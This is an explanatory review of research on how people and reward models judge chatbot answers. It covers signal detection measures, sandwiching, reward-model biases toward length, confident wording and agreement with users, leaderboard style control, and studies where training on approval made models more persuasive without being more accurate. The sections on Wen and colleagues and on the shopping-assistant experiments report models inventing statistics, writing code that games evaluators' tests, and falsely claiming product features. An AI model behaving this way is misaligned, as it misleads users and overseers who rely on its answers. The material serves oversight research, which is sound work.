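Paying participants to find mistakes also makes the experiment less like ordinary use, because most people who read a chatbot's answers aren't paid to check them. The results show how well people can judge answers when they have a reason to try.

Researchers can also ask people to rate an answer again once they know how it turned out. The change in rating shows how much the first rating depended on not knowing the outcome. The method suits code and forecasts better than medical advice. It can also underrate good answers, since a sensible forecast sometimes turns out wrong.

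Learning about past mistakes doesn't necessarily make people's confidence more accurate. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had done before they started the next three. Participants then fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%, perhaps partly through practice. But when they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 3.9 out of 5 on average.

### Two reasons why people approve more wrong answers

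When people approve more wrong answers than before, they may have become worse at telling right from wrong answers, or just more willing to call an answer right. *Signal detection theory*, which comes from research on the senses, separates these two explanations.

The theory assumes that each answer leaves the reader with an impression of how right it seems. Right answers leave a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. The reader approves any answer whose impression is above some threshold. Two numbers describe the reader:

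- **d′** ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. A reader who can't tell them apart has a d′ of 0.
- **c** describes the threshold. It is negative for readers who tend to approve answers and positive for readers who tend to reject them.

Researchers calculate both from the share of right answers approved and the false positive rate:

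d′ = z(right answers approved) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(right answers approved) + z(false positive rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If readers approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the z values are 0.84 and −0.25, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about −0.3. The table compares these readers with three hypothetical groups they might become.

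| | Right answers approved | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| After: readier to approve | 89% | 55% | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| After: worse at telling the difference | 68% | 55% | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| After: both | 85% | 65% | 0.7 | −0.7 |

Readers may lower their threshold, perhaps because they have learned that the chatbot is usually right, or wrong answers may start to look more like right ones. Either change alone raises the false positive rate from 40% to 55%. A warning to be more careful might undo the first change but would do little about the second. Both changes occur in the final row, which uses the approval rates from the earlier example of a model that became more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

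The gap between the two approval rates can shrink even when readers' discernment hasn't changed. Among readers whose only change was that they became more willing to approve answers, the gap shrank from 40 points to 34, but d′ stayed the same. The gap still matters to a developer who trains a model on approval. Calculating d′ also requires assuming that impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true.

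A before-and-after study of intelligence analysts shows why it is useful to measure d′, the ability to tell AI-generated images from real ones, separately from the threshold for answering "AI". In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts studied 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones during a training session. Their d′ rose by 0.36, while their threshold did not change significantly. This suggests that they became better at telling the images apart, and did not simply learn to answer "AI" more often, as they might have from such an uneven set.

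People who played *Bad News*, an online game meant to teach them to recognise misinformation, rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards, which looked like success. But *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reports that a reanalysis of earlier experiments found that, in all but two cases, the game had made players more suspicious of headlines in general without helping them tell true from false.

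In one of the exceptions, all participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants but swapped the sets for about half of them, and found no significant change in discernment or suspicion. A before-and-after study of AI answers would also need to swap its sets for about half the participants.

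People can also be too reluctant to accept AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with them, people followed it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. Those figures imply a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and inclined to reject both. Yet the AI was right in most of these disagreements. People may have ignored the advice partly because these systems gave a verdict or a probability, not a well-written argument.

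The difference between two mean ratings depends partly on how people use the scale. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, calculated this difference for true and fake news, using hypothetical people who were equally discerning but used a seven-point scale in different ways. It was 1.0 for people who spread their ratings across the scale and 2.2 for those who mostly gave ones and sevens. In the crossed example, too, truth may seem to matter less for fluent answers partly because their ratings are already near the top of the scale.

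Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, a measure that uses only the order of the ratings. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect discernment gives 100%.

### When the standard is wrong

Experts disagree and make mistakes, which can make readers seem worse at spotting wrong answers than they are. Suppose a chatbot gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and an expert panel misjudges 10% of each group. The panel will label 140 answers as wrong, of which 45 are wrong and 95 are right. A reader who judged every answer correctly would approve those 95, and so would appear to have a false positive rate of 68% (95 of 140). If only half of the chatbot's answers were right, the same panel would give that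 reader a false positive rate of 10%.

The standard used to judge answers has to become more accurate as models improve. Having several experts grade each answer independently helps. Hiding the source from them also helps, because some doctors gave answers lower marks when they knew that GPT-3 had written them. Researchers can also analyse answers separately when experts disagree about them. Automatic tests can be inaccurate too. The hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study passed the supplied checks, so a study that used those checks as its standard would have counted the faulty programs as correct.

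Many answers are partly right, so grading whole answers as either right or wrong loses information. Depending on the threshold, an answer with nine correct statements and one wrong date may count as wrong, just like an answer that gives a dangerous dose. Grading each statement separately and recording how serious each error is keeps more of this information, but it takes longer and gives experts more to disagree about.

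An answer can also be right but useless, such as "It depends on your circumstances." A reader may know that a detailed answer contains a small mistake and still sensibly prefer it, so a preference for a less accurate answer doesn't prove that the reader was fooled.

Asking about accuracy and usefulness separately should help, but people don't always judge them separately. Wu and Aji had judges, including GPT-4 and online workers, rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This noticeably improved GPT-4's judgments of accuracy, but not the workers'. Evaluators in a study by Oliveira and colleagues also had separate criteria but still mixed them up.

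### Sandwiching

In most of these designs, people judge answers that researchers have chosen for them. *Sandwiching* instead tests whether people can get good answers from a model that knows more than they do. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed choosing a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get the model to do the task well, without help from the more capable group. For example, people with no medical training might work with a model until they are satisfied that its health advice is reliable. Doctors would then check whether it is.

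Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered questions with and without an AI chatbot from Anthropic. The questions were either difficult multiple-choice exam questions or questions about a story of around 5,000 words that participants had only five minutes to consult.

| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
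|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone (best method) | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

With the model's help, non-experts closed 55% of the gap between themselves and experts on the exam questions and 63% on the story questions. They also did better than the model alone. Some did this by restarting the conversation to see whether the model would repeat its answer, or by asking about each option separately. One participant found that with separate questions, the model did less "inventing plausible context to sell the answer to me".

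Participants became more confident and more accurate when they used the model. On the exam questions, their confidence rose more than their accuracy, from 54% to 80% compared with 57% to 75%. Bowman and colleagues also combined the participants' answers, giving more weight to confident ones. When the combined confidence was at its maximum of 99%, the answers were right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the story questions.

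The experiment was small, with five participants per task. The researchers excluded one from each task for doing too well without the model to count as a non-expert. No experts took part, since both sets of questions came with answer keys. Unlike ordinary users, participants learned the right answer after each question, although their accuracy barely improved from the first half of the work to the second.

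In the British medical trial, participants had to name possible conditions themselves, and those with a chatbot did much worse than the chatbot alone. Bowman and colleagues' participants had four options to choose from and 100 questions to practise on, so their results are probably better evidence of what people can learn to do than of how most people use a chatbot. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to a more open-ended task, in which non-experts describe the software they want and an AI builds it.

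A commenter on Cotra's proposal compared non-experts using a model to a business owner drawing up a contract with a lawyer. The owner knows what the contract is for, and the lawyer knows the law. The commenter expected an owner who was also a legal expert to get a much better contract, and thought centuries of practice had not solved the problem.

Sandwiching can measure the difference between perceived and verified quality only while some experts are still better than the model. Cotra hopes that methods that let non-experts match experts will keep working once a model is better than everyone, but by then no expert will be able to check whether they do.

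## What do human preference data and reward models favour besides correctness?

In preference data, people tend to favour answers that sound assertive, run long, use lists and agree with the user. Reward models learn these preferences and sometimes exaggerate them. The preferences are partly reasonable, because a longer or tidier answer is often more useful, but an answer can score highly for these features and still be wrong.

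### How a choice becomes a score

Most reward models learn from people's choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two answers' scores into a predicted probability that people prefer one to the other. For each recorded choice, the training loss is −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). Reducing this loss raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, whether or not the chosen answer was right.

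If r is an answer's score and P is the chance that people prefer A to B, then the gap between the scores is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

A reward model therefore gives points to any feature that consistently sways readers' choices. Suppose readers choose the right answer over an equally long wrong one 65% of the time, and the longer of two equally accurate answers 75% of the time. Being right is then worth 0.62 points and being longer 1.10. If the two effects add up, a long wrong answer outscores a short right one by 0.48 points, and the model predicts readers will choose it 62% of the time.

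The reward model in this invented example has learned the readers' tastes perfectly. Real reward models also make mistakes of their own.

### Assertive wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone makes errors harder to spot. They gave five language models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative while writing summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors after being told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then checked a subset more carefully.

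| Tone | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked errors in half as many assertive answers as ordinary ones, although the researchers found errors in at least as many. Their percentages correspond to about 14 errors in 57 assertive answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 6 in 48 cautious ones, which are too few to show that assertive answers had more errors. The cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

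The crowdworkers' figures probably understate what individual workers noticed, because Hosking and colleagues used the most common of several verdicts on each answer. But they did this for every tone, so it doesn't explain why the workers missed more errors in assertive answers.

More assertive answers also got higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. The causation could run in either direction, since good answers may sound more assured. In a separate set of answers, factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than refusals to answer did. Crowdworkers marked the errors unreliably, which may explain some of that difference, because it would make errors seem to affect the ratings less than they did.

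Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test on reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They added a random confidence score to the end of two copies of the same answer, from 0 to 3 on one and from 7 to 10 on the other. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the answer. When the researchers put high confidence on the rejected answer and low confidence on the chosen one, the models favoured the rejected answer far more often than before.

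Leng and colleagues point out that preference data rarely contain such confidence scores. The reward models therefore probably didn't learn to favour high scores from people who chose a "9" over a "2", and may have generalised from a broader preference for confident wording.

### Length

Length can account for nearly all of what a language model gains from training on a reward model. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a small language model on three sets of preferences. To see how much of the increase in reward came from longer answers, they sorted answers into narrow bands of length and measured how much the reward rose within each band. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

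| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human raters | Upvotes on a Q&A site | AI-generated |
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT raters only slightly preferred longer answers, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most of the examples, and that their most confident predictions usually favoured the longer answer, even when people had chosen the shorter one. When a reward model fails to learn why people preferred most answers, even a weak, easily learned pattern can dominate its scores.

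The share for Stack is higher partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length, so they had little room to grow.

The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. AI judges standing in for people preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the untrained model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after training with the ordinary reward model. A preference for long answers doesn't fully explain this, because picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model produced even longer answers that won only 48% of the time. Training for length also seems to have made the answers more descriptive.

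### Lists, jargon and vague claims

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of reward models and people for five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery. A language model rewrote answers to add one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, for example, physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis"; in the vague version, exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". Three people judged each pair of answers, with 100 pairs per feature.

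The reward models and people both chose the version with a list most of the time, and about equally often. They differed much more on jargon and vagueness, where the models disagreed with the majority of human judges in more than half of the pairs, compared with the roughly 50% disagreement that random choice would have produced.

Some of these preferences also appear, more weakly, in the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. As with length, a slight bias in the data can become a strong one in the reward model. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples making up less than 1% of the data are enough to create a significant preference for particular formats.

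Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three leading models from early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models chose the flattering version of an answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Newer models may do better, but if they don't, replacing human raters with AI judges could make the problem of flattery worse.

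### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* means telling users what they already believe or want to hear, at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether preference data encourage it. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive the answers were, and then used those features to predict which answer people had chosen.

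Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of whether an answer was chosen, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, on 266 common misconceptions. In each case a user stated the misconception, and the reward model scored a well-written answer that agreed and an answer that corrected the user.

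- When the correction gave no explanation, the reward model preferred the sycophantic answer 95% of the time.
- When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred the correction. For the hardest misconceptions, it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

The 95% figure is weak evidence about how truth affects preference, because a bare "that's wrong" is also less helpful. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, but the sycophantic answers had an advantage there too, because the researchers generated 4,096 of them for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

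Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had no internet access, and they weren't the users who held the mistaken belief. People judging an answer that flatters their own views might do worse.

More recent work suggests that preference data are a smaller cause of sycophancy than many researchers had assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three datasets, including Anthropic's, and reports that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. The biggest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy comes mainly from earlier stages of training, in which a model learns from ordinary text and then from example answers. Sharma and colleagues had also noticed sycophancy before reinforcement learning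 began.

### Public rankings

The best-known public ranking of language models also depends on which answers people like. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, a user types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model to score each language model rather than each answer.

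In August 2024 the organisation behind the ranking introduced *style control*, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. It adds terms for style to the equation:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = strength of A − strength of B + sum of (style coefficient × style difference)

The style differences cover length, headers, bold text and lists. The length difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), so 20 extra tokens matter more between short answers than between long ones. LMSYS then rescaled the differences to make the coefficients comparable.

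Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, and none of the others was above 0.031. If the rescaling was in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one would win about 56% of the time. The effect on any one vote is modest, but the leading models were close enough for it to change their order.

| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
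|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later added variables for tone and emojis to the equation. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Once the equation accounted for the other features, though, tone had a small effect compared with length, and emojis had almost none.

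#### The Llama 4 dispute

When Meta launched its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version it released to the public. LMArena responded that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025).

LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. In these, the model consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, The Decoder (2025) reported. The public version later ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

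The experimental version also dropped in rank when Chen and colleagues controlled for style and tone. That suggests style was part of its appeal, but the two versions may have differed in other ways, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a company that puts a model on the leaderboard before releasing it publicly must confirm that the listed and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

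Companies may still test several variants privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises this practice and the selective reporting of scores. If a company tests ten equally good variants and each score has a random error of about 10 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 15 points better than it is, on average. Arena now treats such scores as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after release. These votes should correct the error due to luck, but not any advantage from choosing the variant whose style voters liked most.

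#### Do voters choose wrong answers?

Human voters sometimes prefer wrong answers, but there seems to be no published audit that shows how often. Surge AI gives an example in which a voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which is nearly twice as large (117 square inches against 64). Surge AI sells data labelling, so it has an interest in criticising votes from unpaid volunteers, and a single example can't show that such votes are common.

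Evidence also suggests that votes respond to substance. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimates that improvements in model intelligence account for 61% of the average user's welfare gain, and 71% for coding. Other qualities could account for much of the rest, and some of them, such as clarity, are also worth having.

### When is a taste for length or lists a mistake?

Long, structured answers often help readers. A longer answer can include a step or a warning that a shorter one leaves out, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. LMSYS notes that showing the steps in a reasoning question can make an answer both longer and better. A preference for length or structure is a bias only to the extent that it is unrelated to usefulness.

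How much of a feature's effect is bias depends on the feature. A random confidence score contains no useful information, so its entire effect on a reward model is bias, and the same is true of an answer's position on the screen. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons in March 2026, and the votes it collected this way favoured the answer on the left. The evidence that the preference for assertive wording is a bias is also fairly strong, because the crowdworkers missed errors that a more careful check found.

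Lists are the weakest example of reward models favouring a feature more than people do, since people liked them about as much. Length is a stronger example, though not the strongest. Hosking and colleagues' raters sensibly preferred longer answers until they became repetitive. But training barely raised the WebGPT reward model's scores for answers of the same length, which suggests that the model wasn't using length mainly as a sign of useful content.

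In the invented example at the start, readers may have had good reasons to like longer answers, but a long wrong answer would still outscore a short right one. A style-controlled ranking may instead give too little credit to a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful information.

### Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

Developers can often stop a reward model from exaggerating people's preferences, but correcting for errors that people never noticed is harder. A reward model that perfectly matched the judgements of Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers would still miss most of the errors in assertive answers.

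Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data by length, removing examples until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and AI judges preferred them to answers from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still followed length closely.

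The same researchers added pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question was ranked above a good answer to a different question. This weakened the link between length and reward on all three datasets without making the reward model less accurate, but the AI judges preferred the resulting answers on only one of them. Subtracting points directly for length worked less well, and on two datasets training failed to raise the reward at all.

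**Adding counterexamples.** Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected answers to include jargon, vague claims or another unwanted feature, then trained the reward models to score the chosen answer higher. On average, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models did about as well as before on a standard test of reward models. The results differed by feature:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
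|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| Lists | +4.7 points |

Results for flattery and lists got worse because the original reward models had favoured flattery less than people did, and lists about as much, so training them to penalise both moved them further from human choices. That may be acceptable for flattery, since people's taste for it is part of the problem.

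**Tying confidence to quality.** Leng and colleagues trained reward models to prefer high stated confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. On a set of school maths problems, a language model trained this way had a calibration error 6.4 points lower than one with ordinary training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. They also tried a version that needs no change to the reward model. It removes the confidence score from the answer, scores what is left, and compares the result with a running average:

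adjusted reward = reward + 2 × (reward − average reward) × (confidence − 0.5)

If an answer states 90% confidence, it gains 0.8 points for scoring one point above average and loses 0.8 for scoring one point below. Neither method requires anyone to know the right answers, which makes both easier to use. But they treat a high reward as a sign that an answer is right, so they could encourage confidence in wrong answers that people like.

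Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange to the start of each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers, and had the Claude 2 reward model score the result. This small addition made the reward model somewhat better at choosing truthful answers, but it still did much worse than a perfect judge would have.

Regression can adjust AI judges' scores to account for answer length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that this adjustment brought an automatic benchmark's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's and made the benchmark harder to game with wordy answers. But Arena's voters also favour longer answers, so closer agreement with them doesn't show that the benchmark measures accuracy better.

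Rating accuracy separately didn't help the online workers in Wu and Aji's experiment, and Hosking and colleagues found a possible reason. When they showed crowdworkers answers to a different prompt, the workers rated the answers as less factual as well as less relevant, although their instructions were to judge factual accuracy separately. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a smaller pool of trained raters with an incentive to be careful, which would presumably cost more per judgment.

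## Does training on human approval make models more convincing but no more accurate?

Training on human approval can make models more convincing but no more accurate, especially when neither the people giving approval nor the reward model can properly check the answers. In the best-known experiment, RLHF made two small models more convincing but barely more accurate. When other researchers reran part of it with a newer model and gave that model the texts the questions were about, accuracy rose sharply. Later experiments on shopping advice and political persuasion showed that optimising for people's reactions can lower accuracy, though neither used ordinary RLHF.

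### Approval rose and accuracy didn't

Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, small even by 2024 standards, on a reading task and a programming task. People judged 250 answers from each model before and after training.

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but the average passage is about 5,000 tokens long and would take most people around 15 minutes to read.

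For the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they made up.

Wen and colleagues used three different rewards:

- **Reading, task-specific:** a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments.
- **Reading, general:** a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.
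- **Programming:** a rule, modelled on the few simple tests that evaluators wrote, that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of the benchmark's tests. The rule's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' at 0.59, almost as closely as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other's (0.63).

| | Reading, task-specific | Reading, general | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
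| Change in correctness | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They probably also approved fewer correct answers than before. About half of the answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in the false positive rate would by itself have raised approval by about 12 points, but approval rose by only six.

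Error rates rose for more than 70% of the evaluators on the reading task and for nine of the ten on the programming task, so a few unlucky evaluators don't explain the results. Laziness doesn't explain them either. People used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues had also dropped applicants who did badly in a trial, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued, so ordinary readers might be easier to mislead.

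### How the answers changed

On the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the trained model's evidence more convincing. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The untrained model defended the wrong answer with a vague argument about publishers' savings. The trained model defended it by citing statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as made up, such as a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. An evaluator wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

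The untrained model also sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. The trained model was more consistent.

The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read because they had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators therefore had to rely on tests, and the programs tended to pass the tests evaluators thought of. In one case, the evaluator was more impressed by the trained model's program, which passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the benchmark's.

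Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, and misleading answers that arise without such instructions may be hard to detect automatically. Wen and colleagues tested a method that examines a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified faulty code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than chance on these models' answers.

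As a control, the researchers trained models with a reward for choosing the right answer on the reading task or writing a program that passed all the tests. These models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. False positives rose much less than under the other rewards. On the reading task, the model chose better answers but wasn't rewarded for arguing for them well, so evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer who looked only at approval could have chosen a more persuasive model over a more accurate one.

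### Was the experiment a fair test of RLHF?

The reading experiment was not a fair test of ordinary RLHF, because the model had little chance to learn to answer correctly. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's training code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question.

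The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument. Without the passage, they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models learned to pick either option A almost every time or option B almost every time, and then to argue for that choice.

They reran the version with the general reward model under three conditions:

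| Setup | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Close to the original | Reward rose, accuracy fell slightly |
| Newer model and new prompts, passages still cut | Accuracy stayed near chance, but did not fall as reward rose |
| Newer model and new prompts, full passages | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |

The full passages clearly made a large difference to accuracy. Chandna and colleagues also conclude that the missing text entirely caused the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. Their results don't support that, because the pattern did not return when they cut the passages again. The newer model or the new prompts must have contributed to its disappearance. Either way, the original result seems fragile.

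Wen and colleagues told the critics that the information was limited by design, since human raters can't read everything either. This is a reasonable defence of limiting what the reward model saw, because its position was much like that of a rater with three minutes. It is harder to defend cutting the text for the model that had to answer, and the paper doesn't mention that cut. A chatbot can usually read a document that a user asks about. The experiment is more like asking a chatbot about something it knows nothing about, rewarding it for sounding right, and never giving it credit for admitting ignorance.

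Chandna and colleagues ran no human study, so it is unclear whether the wrong answers that remained in their rerun became more convincing. If the false positive rate rose from 47% to 70%, as in the original, readers would approve about 24 wrong answers in every hundred answers before training (47% of 51) and about 20 afterwards (70% of 28). They would approve slightly fewer wrong answers overall, even though each one would be harder to catch.

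The programming result has fewer problems, although Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the training. They found that the training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. These limits don't easily explain why wrong programs passed so many of the evaluators' tests, but rewarding the model for passing two easy tests does.

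But the reward in the programming experiment came from an automatic check that was too easy, not from what people liked, so the result is as much evidence about weak tests as about human approval.

### An assistant trained to satisfy shoppers

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a setting in which customers find out later whether the advice was right. A shopping assistant helps a customer choose between three products, such as televisions. The assistant can see a table of the products' features, with some entries possibly missing, but the customer can't and has to ask.

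The researchers trained Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 comparisons between conversations. A larger language model played the customer and made the comparisons, so the approval in training was simulated. It judged each conversation before being told whether the product had the feature the customer wanted.

As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose but their purchases got worse. The researchers scored each purchase on what they call true utility, which was −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. For one model, the average score fell below zero, so customers would have done better on average to buy nothing.

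*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what the assistants had learned to say. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without concern for whether it is true. The researchers controlled what the table listed about the feature the customer wanted, and counted how often the assistant claimed that the product had it.

| What the table said | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
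|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common. Before training, about 73% of the assistant's claims that a product had the feature matched the table, and afterwards 39% did.

Most of this change came from the assistant's greater readiness to say yes, which signal detection theory describes as a lower threshold. In a comparison limited to products that had the feature and products that lacked it, the threshold, c, fell from about 0 to −1.2. The assistant also became worse at telling the two groups apart, as d′ fell from about 2.3 to 1.5. Its claims still carried some information, but a customer who simply believed them would often have been misled.

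The assistant could apparently still retrieve the facts. The researchers asked it about the same points in multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They calculated a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the size of the correlation between those probabilities and what the assistant told customers. The index is 0 if the claims follow the probabilities exactly and 1 if they are unrelated. A consistent liar would also score 0, because the index ignores whether the correlation is positive or negative. The index rose by about 0.29 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

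They also used an AI judge to look for subtler ways of misleading people. *Paltering* means using true statements to give a false impression, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but not its high risk. Paltering became much more common after training, and the loss of utility associated with it grew from 0.49 to 0.89. These results are less reliable than the counts of false claims, because people who labeled the same texts agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

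The setting favours the effect because the customer can't check anything at the time and is happiest to hear that the cheapest product has the desired feature. On more varied tasks, the same training raised the four kinds of misleading talk by only about 4 to 10 percentage points.

### Does it help to ask for feedback later?

In the shopping experiments, asking for feedback after the consequences were known helped a great deal. Liang and colleagues call this method *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS). The simulated customer makes a purchase, learns how it turned out, and then rates the assistant. If the assistant lied about a television's resolution, the customer knows by then and gives it a bad rating.

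In training, a language model simulates the outcome too. That model could get the outcome wrong, but it isn't given the assistant's answers to the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by making the outcome sound better than it is.

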